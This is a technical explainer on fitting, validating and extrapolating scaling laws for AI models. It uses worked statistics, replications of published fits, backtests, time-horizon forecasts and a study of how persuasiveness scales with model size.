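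Giving each family its own offset recovers the slope of 10 for a fixed recipe. The slope of 14.5 would be right for the next generation of models only if recipes kept improving with compute at the same rate. A forecast for a new family must also allow for its unknown offset, and two families provide very little evidence of how much offsets vary.

### Errors in estimated compute

Random errors in the scores scatter the points but don't bias the slope of a straight line. Random errors in compute make the line too flat. The models with the highest estimated compute tend to be ones whose compute the researcher overestimated, so their scores are lower than their position on the axis would suggest. The opposite happens at the low end. On average, the fitted slope is approximately

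b × V / (V + σ²)

where b is the true slope, V is the variance of the true values of z and σ is the typical error in z.

The eight invented models have a variance in log10 compute of V = 1.31. If their compute estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two (σ = 0.30), the fitted slope would fall by 6%, from 18.8 to 17.6 points per decade. If eight models covered only one decade of compute, V would be 0.11 and the same errors would reduce the slope by 46%. The same formula applies to the exponent of a power law fitted as a straight line on log-log axes.

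If every compute estimate is too high by the same factor, the line moves sideways but its slope doesn't change. If the estimates are accurate for small models but too low for the largest, the line becomes too steep. Family offsets can make the flattening worse, because the fit then relies on the smaller differences in compute within each family. But if a wrong assumption about a developer's hardware affects all of its models equally, the offset removes that error.

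If σ is known, dividing the fitted slope by V/(V + σ²) corrects it. The corrected slope makes sense for a developer who knows how much compute it plans to use. The flatter, uncorrected slope is better for predicting a score from an equally uncertain outside estimate of compute, provided the new model comes from a similar compute range.

Li and colleagues found that replacing a detailed count of training compute with C = 6ND had no visible effect on their fitted laws. Leaving the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, out of N had a much larger effect in one dataset, and the gap grew at larger scales.

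### R-squared and residuals

R² compares the squared residuals with those from a flat line at the average score:

R² = 1 − Σ(observed − fitted)² / Σ(observed − average)²

For the straight line through the invented scores, this is 1 − 133.1/3,835.8 = 0.965.

R² depends heavily on the range of compute. With a slope of 10 points per decade of compute and a typical scatter of 5 points, R² is about 0.25 for models spread evenly over one decade and 0.84 for models spread evenly over four, although the line is equally accurate in both cases. Fits with R² near 1 can also differ substantially in how well they extrapolate. In one test by Videau and colleagues, the Chinchilla law had an R² of 0.995 and Skaling had 0.998, but their errors at larger parameter counts were 1.48% and 0.47%.

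Residuals show where the curve is wrong. In order of compute, those of the straight line are

+7.1, 0.0, −4.7, −5.9, −3.1, +1.4, +3.6, +1.6

The line is too high in the middle and too low towards the ends. Adding a squared term changes the residuals to

+2.1, −0.7, −2.6, −2.3, +0.5, +3.5, +2.9, −3.4

The last residual is now negative because the quadratic keeps getting steeper while the scores have started to level off. Together, the two sets of residuals suggest an S-shaped curve.

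With real, noisy scores, eight residuals would be less conclusive. Five positive and three negative residuals in random order form three or fewer runs of the same sign 14% of the time, so the signs alone are weak evidence against the line.

The size of the residuals is more informative if the noise is known. On a 500-question test, these scores would have standard errors of 1.5 to 2.2 points. Dividing each residual by its standard error, then squaring and summing, gives 32, whereas sampling error alone would give about 6. This is strong evidence against the line if sampling is the only source of noise. If models also differed by 6.5 points for reasons unrelated to compute, residuals of this size would not be surprising.

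Plotting residuals by family also helps. In the two-family example, the pooled line leaves residuals of +1.5, −3.0 and −7.5 for the older family and +7.5, +3.0 and −1.5 for the newer one. Within each family, the residuals fall by 4.5 points per decade of compute because the pooled slope is too steep by that amount.

Small residuals without a pattern don't rule out overfitting. The largest model's residual can also be misleadingly small because its score has a large effect on the fitted line. In the invented example, raising that score by one point raises the line at that model's compute by 0.42 points.

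### AIC and BIC

For n models with normally distributed errors, the two criteria are

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

S is the sum of squared residuals, and k is the number of fitted constants, including the size of the noise. The small-sample version, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to AIC. Only differences between values matter, and lower is better.

The table applies them to three curves fitted to the invented scores. The leave-one-out error is the typical error in predicting each model's score from a curve fitted to the other models. The true score at z = 26 is 94.2%.

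| Curve | R² | AIC | BIC | AICc | Leave-one-out error (points) | Prediction at z = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.965 | 28.5 | 28.7 | 34.5 | 5.8 | 113.8% |
| Quadratic | 0.987 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 35.8 | 5.6 | 140.0% |
| Cubic | 0.999 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 82.0% |

The cubic scores clearly best on AIC and BIC, but it is already falling at z = 26. The line scores best on AICc, but it has passed 100% by that point. With only eight models, the AICc ranking can depend on whether k counts the size of the noise. Some published calculations leave it out, which here changes the AICc values to 28.9, 26.5 and 18.4 and makes the cubic best.

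These criteria compare only the forms someone has tried, and they measure fit only within the range of the data. The forms must also be compared on the same data and scale. For example, comparing a fit to ln y with a fit to y requires adding 2 Σ ln y to the AIC of the logarithmic fit. The formulas assume independent errors, so using several models from one family, or successive checkpoints from one training run, can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

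In Rovai's toy experiments, the form that most often had the lowest AIC changed twice as data accumulated. The horizontal axis is the number of steps a program has spent discovering mathematical rules, not training compute. On the first 30 steps, a curve that levels off had the lowest AIC in four of five runs. On the first 50, a power law had the lowest AIC in three of the five. On the first 200 or more, the levelling curve had the lowest AIC in all five.

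However, when Rovai fitted both curves to the first 100 steps and predicted the next 400, the power law did better in all five runs. Its typical errors ranged from 11 to 130 rules, compared with 78 to 504 for the levelling curve. In forecasts of the growth of two real mathematics libraries, the levelling curve's error was about seven times smaller for Mathlib's new files, but the power law's was about 67 times smaller for the other library's recorded changes.

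### Leaving out models and families

Leave-one-model-out cross-validation mostly tests interpolation, because all but two of the omitted models lie between others on the compute axis. It therefore does little to show that the cubic will turn downwards. It can also understate the prediction error for a new developer's models. In the two-family example, the pooled line has a leave-one-model-out error of 6 points. With an offset for each family, the error would be zero, because the remaining models in a family determine its offset exactly.

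Leave-one-family-out cross-validation removes all of a family's models together. The error is then 15 points for every model, since a line fitted to either family misses the other by that amount. This error is a much better guide to how well the curve would predict a new family's results. But a dataset with five families allows only five such tests, and one unusual family can dominate the average. Neither method replaces a test on models larger than any in the fit.

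### Expected log predictive density

Squared error evaluates only the central prediction, while expected log predictive density (ELPD) also evaluates the stated uncertainty. ELPD can be estimated by leaving out each model or model family in turn, fitting the curve to the rest, and summing the log probability densities that the fits assign to the held-out scores. A higher ELPD is better.

Suppose the predictive distribution is normal and its mean misses the observed value by 5 points. The log density at the observed value is −4.7 if the standard deviation is 2 points, −3.0 if it is 5 and −3.9 if it is 20. ELPD therefore penalises both overconfident and vague predictions.

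A difference in ELPD needs a standard error, which is roughly √n times the standard deviation of the differences for individual models. If one form is ahead by an average of 0.2 on each of 15 models and these differences have a standard deviation of 1, the total lead is 3.0 with a standard error of 3.9, so it could easily be due to chance. Looking at the individual differences also helps, because one very surprising score can decide the comparison. As with AIC, the form with the best ELPD may still be a poor curve if all the candidates are poor.

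### Bootstrap intervals and correlated constants

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing models at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original. The researcher refits the curve, repeats this thousands of times and reports a range such as the middle 95% of the estimates. If models come in families, drawing whole families is better. Small datasets make the method unreliable. With eight models, the new dataset contains only about five different ones on average, and it omits the largest model 34% of the time.

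The bootstrap intervals are reliable only if the fitted form is right. In four of Rovai's five runs, the intervals for the levelling curve over the full 500 steps were very narrow, even though that form had forecast worse than the power law in all five runs. In the remaining run, the constant that should make growth level off came out negative, which suggests that it was fitting some other bend in the data.

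Constants can be very uncertain even when the curve itself is not. In L = E + AC^(−α), raising α by 0.01 divides C^(−α) by 1.6 at 10²¹ FLOP, but raising A by about 60% almost cancels the change throughout a narrow range of compute. The estimates of A and α are therefore strongly correlated. Writing the law as

L = E + A₀(C/10²¹)^(−α)

removes most of this correlation if the data are centred near 10²¹ FLOP, since A₀ is simply the reducible loss there. It doesn't remove the trade-off between E and α, so a strong correlation between those two is still a warning about extrapolation. For a forecast, it is more useful to report an interval for the predicted loss than separate intervals for each constant.

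### The replication of Hoffmann's third method

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method fitted all five constants of the Chinchilla law together. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants left residuals that weren't centred on zero. Most of the problem came from rounding. The Chinchilla paper gave β as 0.28, while comments in its source files gave 0.2849. At 10¹¹ training tokens, this rounding makes the data term 13% too large and the predicted loss about 0.04 too high. Because B and β are strongly correlated, rounding one without adjusting the other made the fit worse.

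The extra digits removed most of the visible misfit, but a full refit was still clearly better, raising the log-likelihood from 838 to 880. Hoffmann et al. had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the search stopped too early. They later confirmed this.

| Constant | Hoffmann, unrounded | Refitted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
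| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for the best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The early stopping also explains Hoffmann's narrow confidence intervals, because the bootstrap fits barely moved from their starting points. The interval for the last exponent in the table was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues ran 4,000 bootstrap fits and got an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs, an interval as narrow as Hoffmann's would need about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

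The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The refitted ones imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants predict a loss of 1.92 and the refitted ones predict 1.97.

The refit has its own errors, because the colours on the graph gave each loss only to within about 0.01. It doesn't overturn the main advice to increase parameters and data together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice held up under several changes to the analysis.

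### Different curves with nearly the same error

Even when the search for the best-fitting constants succeeds, the forecast can remain very uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP from a power law whose exponent changes once, then added 2% noise. They fitted an ordinary power law with a floor and found two sets of constants whose fitting errors differed by less than 0.12%. But at 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

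The range of such curves was found with a method called branch and bound. It divides the possible values of the constants into boxes, calculates the lowest error that any curve in each box could have, and discards the boxes whose lowest error is too high. Unlike a grid of starting points, this guarantees that the search hasn't missed a much better fit within the chosen limits.

At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, all the curves whose fitting error is within 1% of the lowest predict losses between 0.12 and 0.24, but the formula that generated the data gives 0.045. The whole range is too high because the fitted curves have a floor and the true curve doesn't. A range of near-equal fits therefore shows how much the forecast varies within one functional form, but it can miss the true value if that form is wrong.

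The 1% limit is also much stricter than a conventional 95% confidence interval. With ten points, such an interval for a single prediction would include curves with up to about 47% more squared error than the best one.

Mlodozeniec and Frei then fitted the Chinchilla law to four sets of real training runs, including Hoffmann's experiments and Meta's for Llama 3. Each set had 81 to 149 runs. They ran a standard search from 3,125 starting points and looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, these alternatives gave 14-fold to 146-fold differences in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

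Some of this spread came from poor optimisation. The standard searches ended with errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. More starting points usually narrowed the range, though on the Llama 3 data a search from 32 did better than one from 3,125. The analysis doesn't account for random differences between repeated training runs.

For a power law in compute alone, a simpler check is to fix E at a series of values, refit A and α each time, and plot the error against E. If the error stays almost constant over a wide range of values of E, the forecast should include the curves from both ends of that range.

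### Testing the fitting methods

Comparing fitting methods on real models takes a lot of compute, so researchers at the University of Freiburg and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre built *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test that needs far less. They trained over 1,000 language models and over 1,000 models that handle images and text, then used the results to train a statistical model that predicts the loss of other configurations. Simulating 100 language-model runs takes 17 seconds on ordinary processors, while the real runs take about 3,500 hours on a GPU.

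The language-model tests compared the Chinchilla law with a Kaplan-style power law, using four ways of choosing which models to train. Each method could use runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and had to predict the best loss at 20 times that compute. Each test was repeated with ten random seeds.

No combination of scaling law and way of choosing runs was best on both kinds of model. Across all four ways, the Chinchilla law usually predicted loss better than the Kaplan-style law. But when the runs came from a method that focuses on the most promising settings, the Kaplan-style law did better on language models and the Chinchilla law on image-and-text models.

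A fit of the Chinchilla law could predict loss well and still predict the best model size poorly. The best size depends on the law's individual constants, and several sets of constants could fit the losses about equally well. A power law fitted directly to the best model sizes was more accurate when the training runs included a range of sizes at each compute budget. The Chinchilla method also failed on image-and-text models because it assumed C ≈ 6ND, which doesn't suit their architecture.

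The "true" losses in these tests are predictions from a statistical model, whose typical error on held-out language-model data was 0.27. That is more than five times the gap between the two Chinchilla predictions of 1.92 and 1.97, so *ScAn-Bench* is better suited to finding large failures than to choosing between two forms that perform almost equally well.

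## Extrapolating beyond the largest model

Most of the checks in the previous section measure how well a curve describes models already in the data. The table shows predictions beyond the last of the eight invented scores, which is at z = 24.5, from nine curves fitted to all eight. The Gompertz and logistic curves have a floor of 25% and the ceilings shown.

| Curve | Largest error in the data (points) | z = 25 | z = 26 |
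|---|---|---|---|
| True curve | – | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Straight line | 7.1 | 95.0% | 113.8% |
| Line with one break | 2.2 | 100.9% | 123.9% |
| Quadratic | 3.5 | 105.6% | 140.0% |
| Cubic | 1.3 | 92.2% | 82.0% |
| Power-2 fractional polynomial | 4.2 | 107.5% | 144.9% |
| Four-knot natural spline | 1.3 | 97.4% | 116.3% |
| Gompertz, ceiling 100% | 4.5 | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 1.5 | 94.2% | 98.6% |
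| Logistic, ceiling 90% | 3.0 | 88.3% | 89.7% |

### A closer fit can give a worse forecast

The power-2 curve fits the scores better than the straight line, but at 10²⁶ FLOP, 1.5 orders of magnitude beyond the data, its prediction is 51 points too high, while the line's is 20 points too high. The Gompertz curve fits about as well as the power-2 curve (R² of 0.987 and 0.986), but its prediction there is only 1.4 points too high, so the two predictions differ by 49 points.

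Least squares can't distinguish between curves that differ only above the largest model, at z = 24.5, because there are no scores there and the curves have identical residuals. The choice has to rest on other information, such as known limits on the score or a record of successful forecasts.

Splines have the same problem even when they fit very closely. The straight tail of the four-knot spline is 22 points too high at z = 26. A spline that matched the true curve's height and slope exactly at the last model would do better, but continuing straight at that slope, 11 points per decade, would still take it to 104% at z = 26. An I-spline would be too low, because it would stay flat at about 87%.

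A GAM with the bending penalty described earlier also continues in a straight line beyond the largest model. A moderate penalty can make its forecast worse than no penalty or a very heavy one. With λ = 0.1 the forecast is 121%, compared with 116% for the unpenalised spline and 114% for the straight line fitted under a very heavy penalty, because the moderate penalty shrinks the S-bend more than the upward bend.

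### What a log-odds link repairs

Fitting the log-odds of a score instead of the score itself keeps every prediction between the chosen limits. A straight line on the log-odds scale, with limits of 0 and 100%, predicts 95.2% at z = 26, which is very close to the true score, but mostly by luck. The same curve misses one of the eight scores by 6.7 points and predicts 20.7% for the smallest model, below the score from guessing. At z = 27 it predicts 97.9%, while the true score levels off just below 95%.

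Using a link doesn't ensure that the ceiling is right. In the table, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is 4.4 percentage points too high at z = 26, and the one with a ceiling of 90% is 4.5 points too low. An error of that size may not matter for comparing test scores, but it matters a lot for estimating failure rates. The curve with the 100% ceiling predicts that the model will get 1.4% of questions wrong, but the true figure is 5.8%.

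A link function also doesn't stop a curve from reversing direction. If the log-odds follow a quadratic with a negative squared term, the predicted score eventually falls toward its minimum as compute grows, while staying within the possible range.

### Backtesting

A backtest checks a form's forecasts against models that already exist. The researcher picks a cutoff, fits the curve to the models at or below it and predicts the scores of the models above it. Repeating this with different cutoffs shows how the error grows with distance, measured in decades as

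log₁₀(C_target / C_max)

where C_max is the largest training compute in the fit. The researcher also has to settle on the form, the ceiling and any exclusions before looking at the held-out scores. Otherwise those scores have helped to choose the curve.

Even a fair backtest can pick the wrong curve. When both curves are fitted to the five smallest invented models, the straight line is 10.5 to 16 points too low for the other three, while the power-2 curve misses by 2.7 to 4.6 points. The power-2 curve easily wins this test but does far worse at z = 26. The held-out models extend only 1.5 decades past the cutoff, and scores rise quickly over most of that range, so a curve that never levels off loses little accuracy on the test.

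*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) was an early argument for judging scaling laws by how well they extrapolate. One example plots an image model's error rate against the number of training images it had seen (not training compute). Power laws with exponents between −0.24 and −0.40 almost overlapped on data up to 500 million images. An exponent of −0.24 fitted that data best, but −0.40 best predicted the error rate between one and two billion images. Ten times the data removes 42% of the reducible error if the exponent is −0.24, and 60% if it is −0.40.

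They also proposed a form that includes both the power law with a floor and the logistic:

(e − e_∞) / (e₀ − e)^a = βx^c

Here e is the error rate, e₀ is the error from guessing, e_∞ is the lowest achievable error and x is the amount of data. Setting a = 0 gives the power law with a floor, and a = 1 gives the Hill curve. On five translation tasks, the typical error in predicted loss averaged about 22% for a plain power law, 4.0% with a floor and 1.5% for the new form. On five language-modelling tasks, the new form and the power law with a floor were nearly tied. But all these tests only doubled the amount of data (0.3 decades).

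Some loss forecasts have stayed accurate much further beyond the fitted runs. For its particle-physics models, *Predict before you train* fitted runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and predicted the loss of five models with up to 113 times as much compute, with a largest error of 0.66%. The choice of functional form still matters for text. *Predictable Scale* (2025) introduced the Farseer law, which had an average error of 0.50% on six held-out combinations of model size and data, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla law.

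### How often test scores follow a regular trend

Test scores scale less predictably than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, plotting scores against validation loss. After a simple transformation of the loss, scores improved smoothly and linearly on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to reveal one, or improved suddenly.

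Some of the remaining 61% are predictable. Lourie and colleagues classify sudden, sigmoidal improvements as irregular because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its lower end, but a researcher with data past the midpoint might forecast such a task quite well.

The design of the experiment can also change the apparent trend. Two studies had ten tasks in common, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends clearly differed between the studies. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study and improved cleanly in the other, which offered models more answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of loss. When scores are plotted against compute, a backtest on one team's models may therefore not apply to another team's, even if both teams report scores on a test with the same name.

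Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training dataset seemed better. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability among models trained on the same data, even when they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer.

### Forecasts that held for about two decades

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, ran a detailed backtest with training compute on the horizontal axis. They used checkpoints from eight Pythia models, covering about five decades of compute, and 128 problems from each of two maths tests. Their metric was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, which they fitted by

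−ln(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀C^(−α)

with separate constants for each k. The target was the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained with 2.16 × 10²² FLOP.

On GSM8K, forecasts for k = 1 and k = 100 attempts became reliable once the fit included checkpoints within about two orders of magnitude of the target. For k = 10,000, the checkpoints had to be within about 1.5 orders of magnitude. When the fit stopped further away, the errors grew and the fitted constants were unstable.

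"Reliable" here means an error of about 10% in −ln(pass@k), for one or 100 attempts. The resulting error in the pass rate depends on the true rate. If the true rate is 2%, the forecast could be from 1.4% to 3.0%, and if it is 50%, from 47% to 54%.

A second law, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, fitted the checkpoints more closely but predicted the target no better overall. A third law used the probability that a model assigns to a worked solution. Its constants stayed stable even when the fit stopped five orders of magnitude below the target, but its forecasts were only about as accurate as those of the other laws. It also needs the target's probabilities as input, so a forecast from compute alone would need another curve to predict them.

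A fit that passes a backtest may still be a poor guide far beyond the largest model. With few attempts, the fitted E₀ on GSM8K was about 2, which implies a pass rate of at most e^(−2), or 14%, however much compute a developer uses. Krajewski and colleagues used the same order of magnitude of compute, with more maths in the training data, and their models scored well over half on the same test. Models can therefore exceed the fitted limit, which may apply only to Pythia's training recipe or may be badly estimated.

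### Single tests and averages

An average over many tests is usually easier to forecast than any single test, because some of the errors cancel. In Krajewski and colleagues' backtest, the direct power law was off by an average of 2.0 points across 12 tests and by 5.6 points on the worst one. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the forecast of the average score across all 12 would typically be off by 0.7 points.

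*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applies the two-stage method to 17 tasks and combines the results into one forecast. For a held-out model trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the predicted score was 0.384 and the observed score was 0.387.

A forecast can be accurate on average across tasks but have a large error on the one task that matters for safety. For example, a regulator interested in cyberattacks would learn little from a combined score if errors on attack tasks and reading comprehension cancelled out.

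### Adding hints so that small models score above zero

All these methods struggle when the smaller models score near zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address this by making the same questions easier by degrees. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
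- Logit mixing combines the model's next-token scores with those of a stronger "teacher" model.

The hint level H sets the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original test. The researchers fit one surface to all the scores:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + exp(−(β₁z + β₂H + β₃))))

F is the score at which weak models stay flat, A is the ceiling, and B is the lower limit of the sigmoid. The forecast for a larger model is the value of the surface at that model's compute and H = 0.

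An invented example shows why hints help. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer are 1.6(z − 25) + 4H. Without hints, models at z = 21 and z = 22 score 0.2% and 0.8%, or about one and four correct answers on a 500-question test. With H = 1, they score 8% and 31%. We can use these higher scores to estimate how quickly the log-odds rise with compute. Comparing hint levels then shows that one unit of H raises the log-odds as much as 2.5 decades of compute. From these two estimates, we can place the midpoint of the original test at z = 25, three decades above the larger model.

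The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, scores without hints stayed near zero until 10²² FLOP, and the largest model scored 25.9%. With half of each solution masked, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. A logit-mixing law fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the largest model's unhinted score to within 3 points, although that model used 1,000 times as much compute as the largest in the fit. A sigmoid fitted to the same smaller models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and the prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10²² FLOP.

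This is a much longer successful extrapolation than Schaeffer and colleagues found for ordinary pass rates, but it was tested on only one target model, trained once. The result also depended on averaging repeated training runs at the smaller scales. Across nine choices of cutoff, the average error was 3.3 points with the repeats and 10.2 points with only the original run at each scale. The baseline was also fairly weak because it had no floor, so small models stuck at 0.5% to 2% probably flattened its slope.

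Truncation and masking don't need a teacher. On Delphi, one predicted too high and the other too low when extrapolating more than tenfold, so van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the two forecasts. They also tested this average on four families of post-trained models, extrapolating in parameter count, using competition maths and a set of very hard academic questions. The averaged forecast for the largest model beat the baseline in 17 of 19 comparisons, including those on Delphi. Its median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the baseline.

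Some of the baseline's errors were very large because two near-zero scores barely constrain a sigmoid. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the baseline predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

The method assumes that hints and compute trade off at a constant rate down to H = 0. It also needs correct worked solutions, which are hard to obtain for problems that nobody has solved. The researchers haven't tested it on safety evaluations, but they suggest a hint could replay part of a successful series of actions and let the model finish the task.

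### Sigmoids and exponentials fitted to the same horizons

An extrapolation can depend heavily on the functional form, as the dispute over how long AI progress will continue at its recent pace shows. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that each model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes people. It fitted an exponential to these "horizons" against release date rather than compute, and found that they doubled about every seven months.

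Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to 15 of the AI models METR evaluated, released up to November 2025. The sigmoid's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was in June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

The two errors are not comparable, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised squared error in its logarithm. Judging both fits by error in the horizon itself favours the sigmoid and gives most of the weight to the newest models. The sigmoid also has an extra constant. Neither error measures how well a curve predicts new models.

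Ge and colleagues then fitted a more elaborate model in which the horizon is the product of two factors, one for the base model and one for its ability to reason before answering. They tried three functional forms for the factors.

| Shape of the two parts | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 204 |
| Spline | 512 |
| Exponential | 2,875 |

In the sigmoid version, growth in the base part began to slow in November 2024, and growth in the reasoning part was forecast to start slowing in June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. A product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time if a new one begins as the last one slows. The forecast therefore depends on whether another improvement as large as reasoning arrives, which the earlier data can't show.

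Later measurements count against the simple sigmoid. A logistic curve that starts at zero can rise to at most twice its height at the inflection point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released two months after the inflection point, so the curve's ceiling should be below about seven hours. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR had revised its set of tasks since the data Ge and colleagues used, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. These measurements don't rule out a later slowdown.

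### Intervals that include doubt about the form

The standard 95% prediction interval for a new score from a straight line is

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (z₀ − z̄)² / Σ(z − z̄)²)

where ŷ is the prediction at z₀, s is the typical residual, n is the number of models and t is about 2.4 with eight models. The last term makes the interval wider as z₀ moves away from the data. For the invented scores at z = 26, it runs from 97% to 131%, which excludes the true score of 94.2%. The same calculation for the power-2 curve gives 132% to 158%. This interval is narrower because the power-2 curve fits better, but it is further from the truth, and the two intervals don't even overlap.

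The formula assumes that the functional form is correct. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) makes the same point about power laws for loss, where the usual uncertainty band widens with distance but treats the floor and the form as known. Narrower claims of uncertainty can also mislead. The combined forecast described above was 0.384 and the observed score was 0.3865 ± 0.0015, but the ± covers only variation across repeated evaluations of the finished model, not uncertainty in the extrapolation.

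A bootstrap interval depends on the chosen form and, as Bryant and Liu point out, leaves out the scatter of a new model around the curve. They instead use conformal prediction, which sets the width of the interval from errors on held-out data. For a forecast at higher compute, the held-out models should be the largest ones, so that their errors also come from extrapolation. In the simplest version, a 90% interval requires at least nine held-out models, and its coverage is guaranteed only if the new model's error is like theirs, which may not be true of a model trained with 100 times as much compute.

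Good coverage on existing models is only part of the evidence that a fit will extrapolate to larger ones. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs 95% intervals for scores on two public leaderboards, and nearly all of the intervals contain the observed score. The intervals for GPQA and MuSR are wide. Most of their width comes from variation between models, so adding more models to the fit would not narrow them much.

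Averaging across functional forms can account for some of the uncertainty about the curve's shape. *Quantifying sources of uncertainty in drug discovery predictions with probabilistic models* (2021) explains that if several models fit equally well, an interval from only one of them is too narrow. The averaged interval is wider where the models' predictions differ more.

The averaged forecast depends heavily on the weights. A common choice is to make each form's weight proportional to exp(−AIC/2). For the line, quadratic and cubic fitted to the invented scores, this gives the cubic more than 99.9% of the weight and a forecast of 82% at z = 26. Using AICc instead gives the line 55% of the weight, the quadratic 29% and the cubic 16%, and the forecast is 116%. Both averages are wrong because the weights measure fit within the data and none of the three forms has a ceiling.

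Bayesian averaging doesn't avoid this. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) notes that the coverage of ordinary Bayesian intervals depends on the models being well specified, and instead calibrates the averaged forecast on held-out data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* uses a broader set of possible curves, including ones that change direction, but its intervals still depend on how likely it assumes each kind of curve to be.

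With eight models, reporting the forecasts of several plausible forms separately is more informative than averaging them. For the invented test, the three curves in the table that stay within the score's limits give 90% to 99% at z = 26, which includes the true value. That range assumes the trend neither breaks nor reverses, and the probability of either can't be estimated from the eight scores.

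## Risk metrics: persuasion, honesty and compute thresholds

Two large experiments have compared functional forms on one measure of risk, how well language models can change people's political views. A curve that levels off fit better in one experiment, and a straight line fit better in the other. There is less data on honesty, which tends to fall on the main benchmark as training compute rises.

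### Single messages and model size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 24 language models on 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college. Participants read one message, or none if they were in the control group, then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. A model's persuasive effect is the average agreement among its readers minus the average in the control group.

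The horizontal axis is parameter count, not training compute. Twenty-two of the models were open-weight, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers gave them all the same instruction training. The sizes of the other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

The preregistered analysis used a log-linear form. A model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 points, and each tenfold increase in parameter count added 2.9 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3), or 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm. Adding quadratic and cubic terms made no significant difference. The slope varied between issues, with a standard deviation of about 2 points per tenfold increase, so on some issues larger models may have had almost no advantage.

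An exploratory analysis then fitted five forms to individual readers' answers. The table shows how far each form's AIC and BIC exceeded the lowest value, and its average error in predicting a language model left out of the fit.

| Form | AIC difference | BIC difference | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
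| Power law | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The choice of curve affects the forecasts. Under the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. Under the power law, the gain could be as much as 5 points. The slope from the preregistered analysis would give gains of 2.9 points at 3 trillion parameters and 5.8 at 30 trillion.

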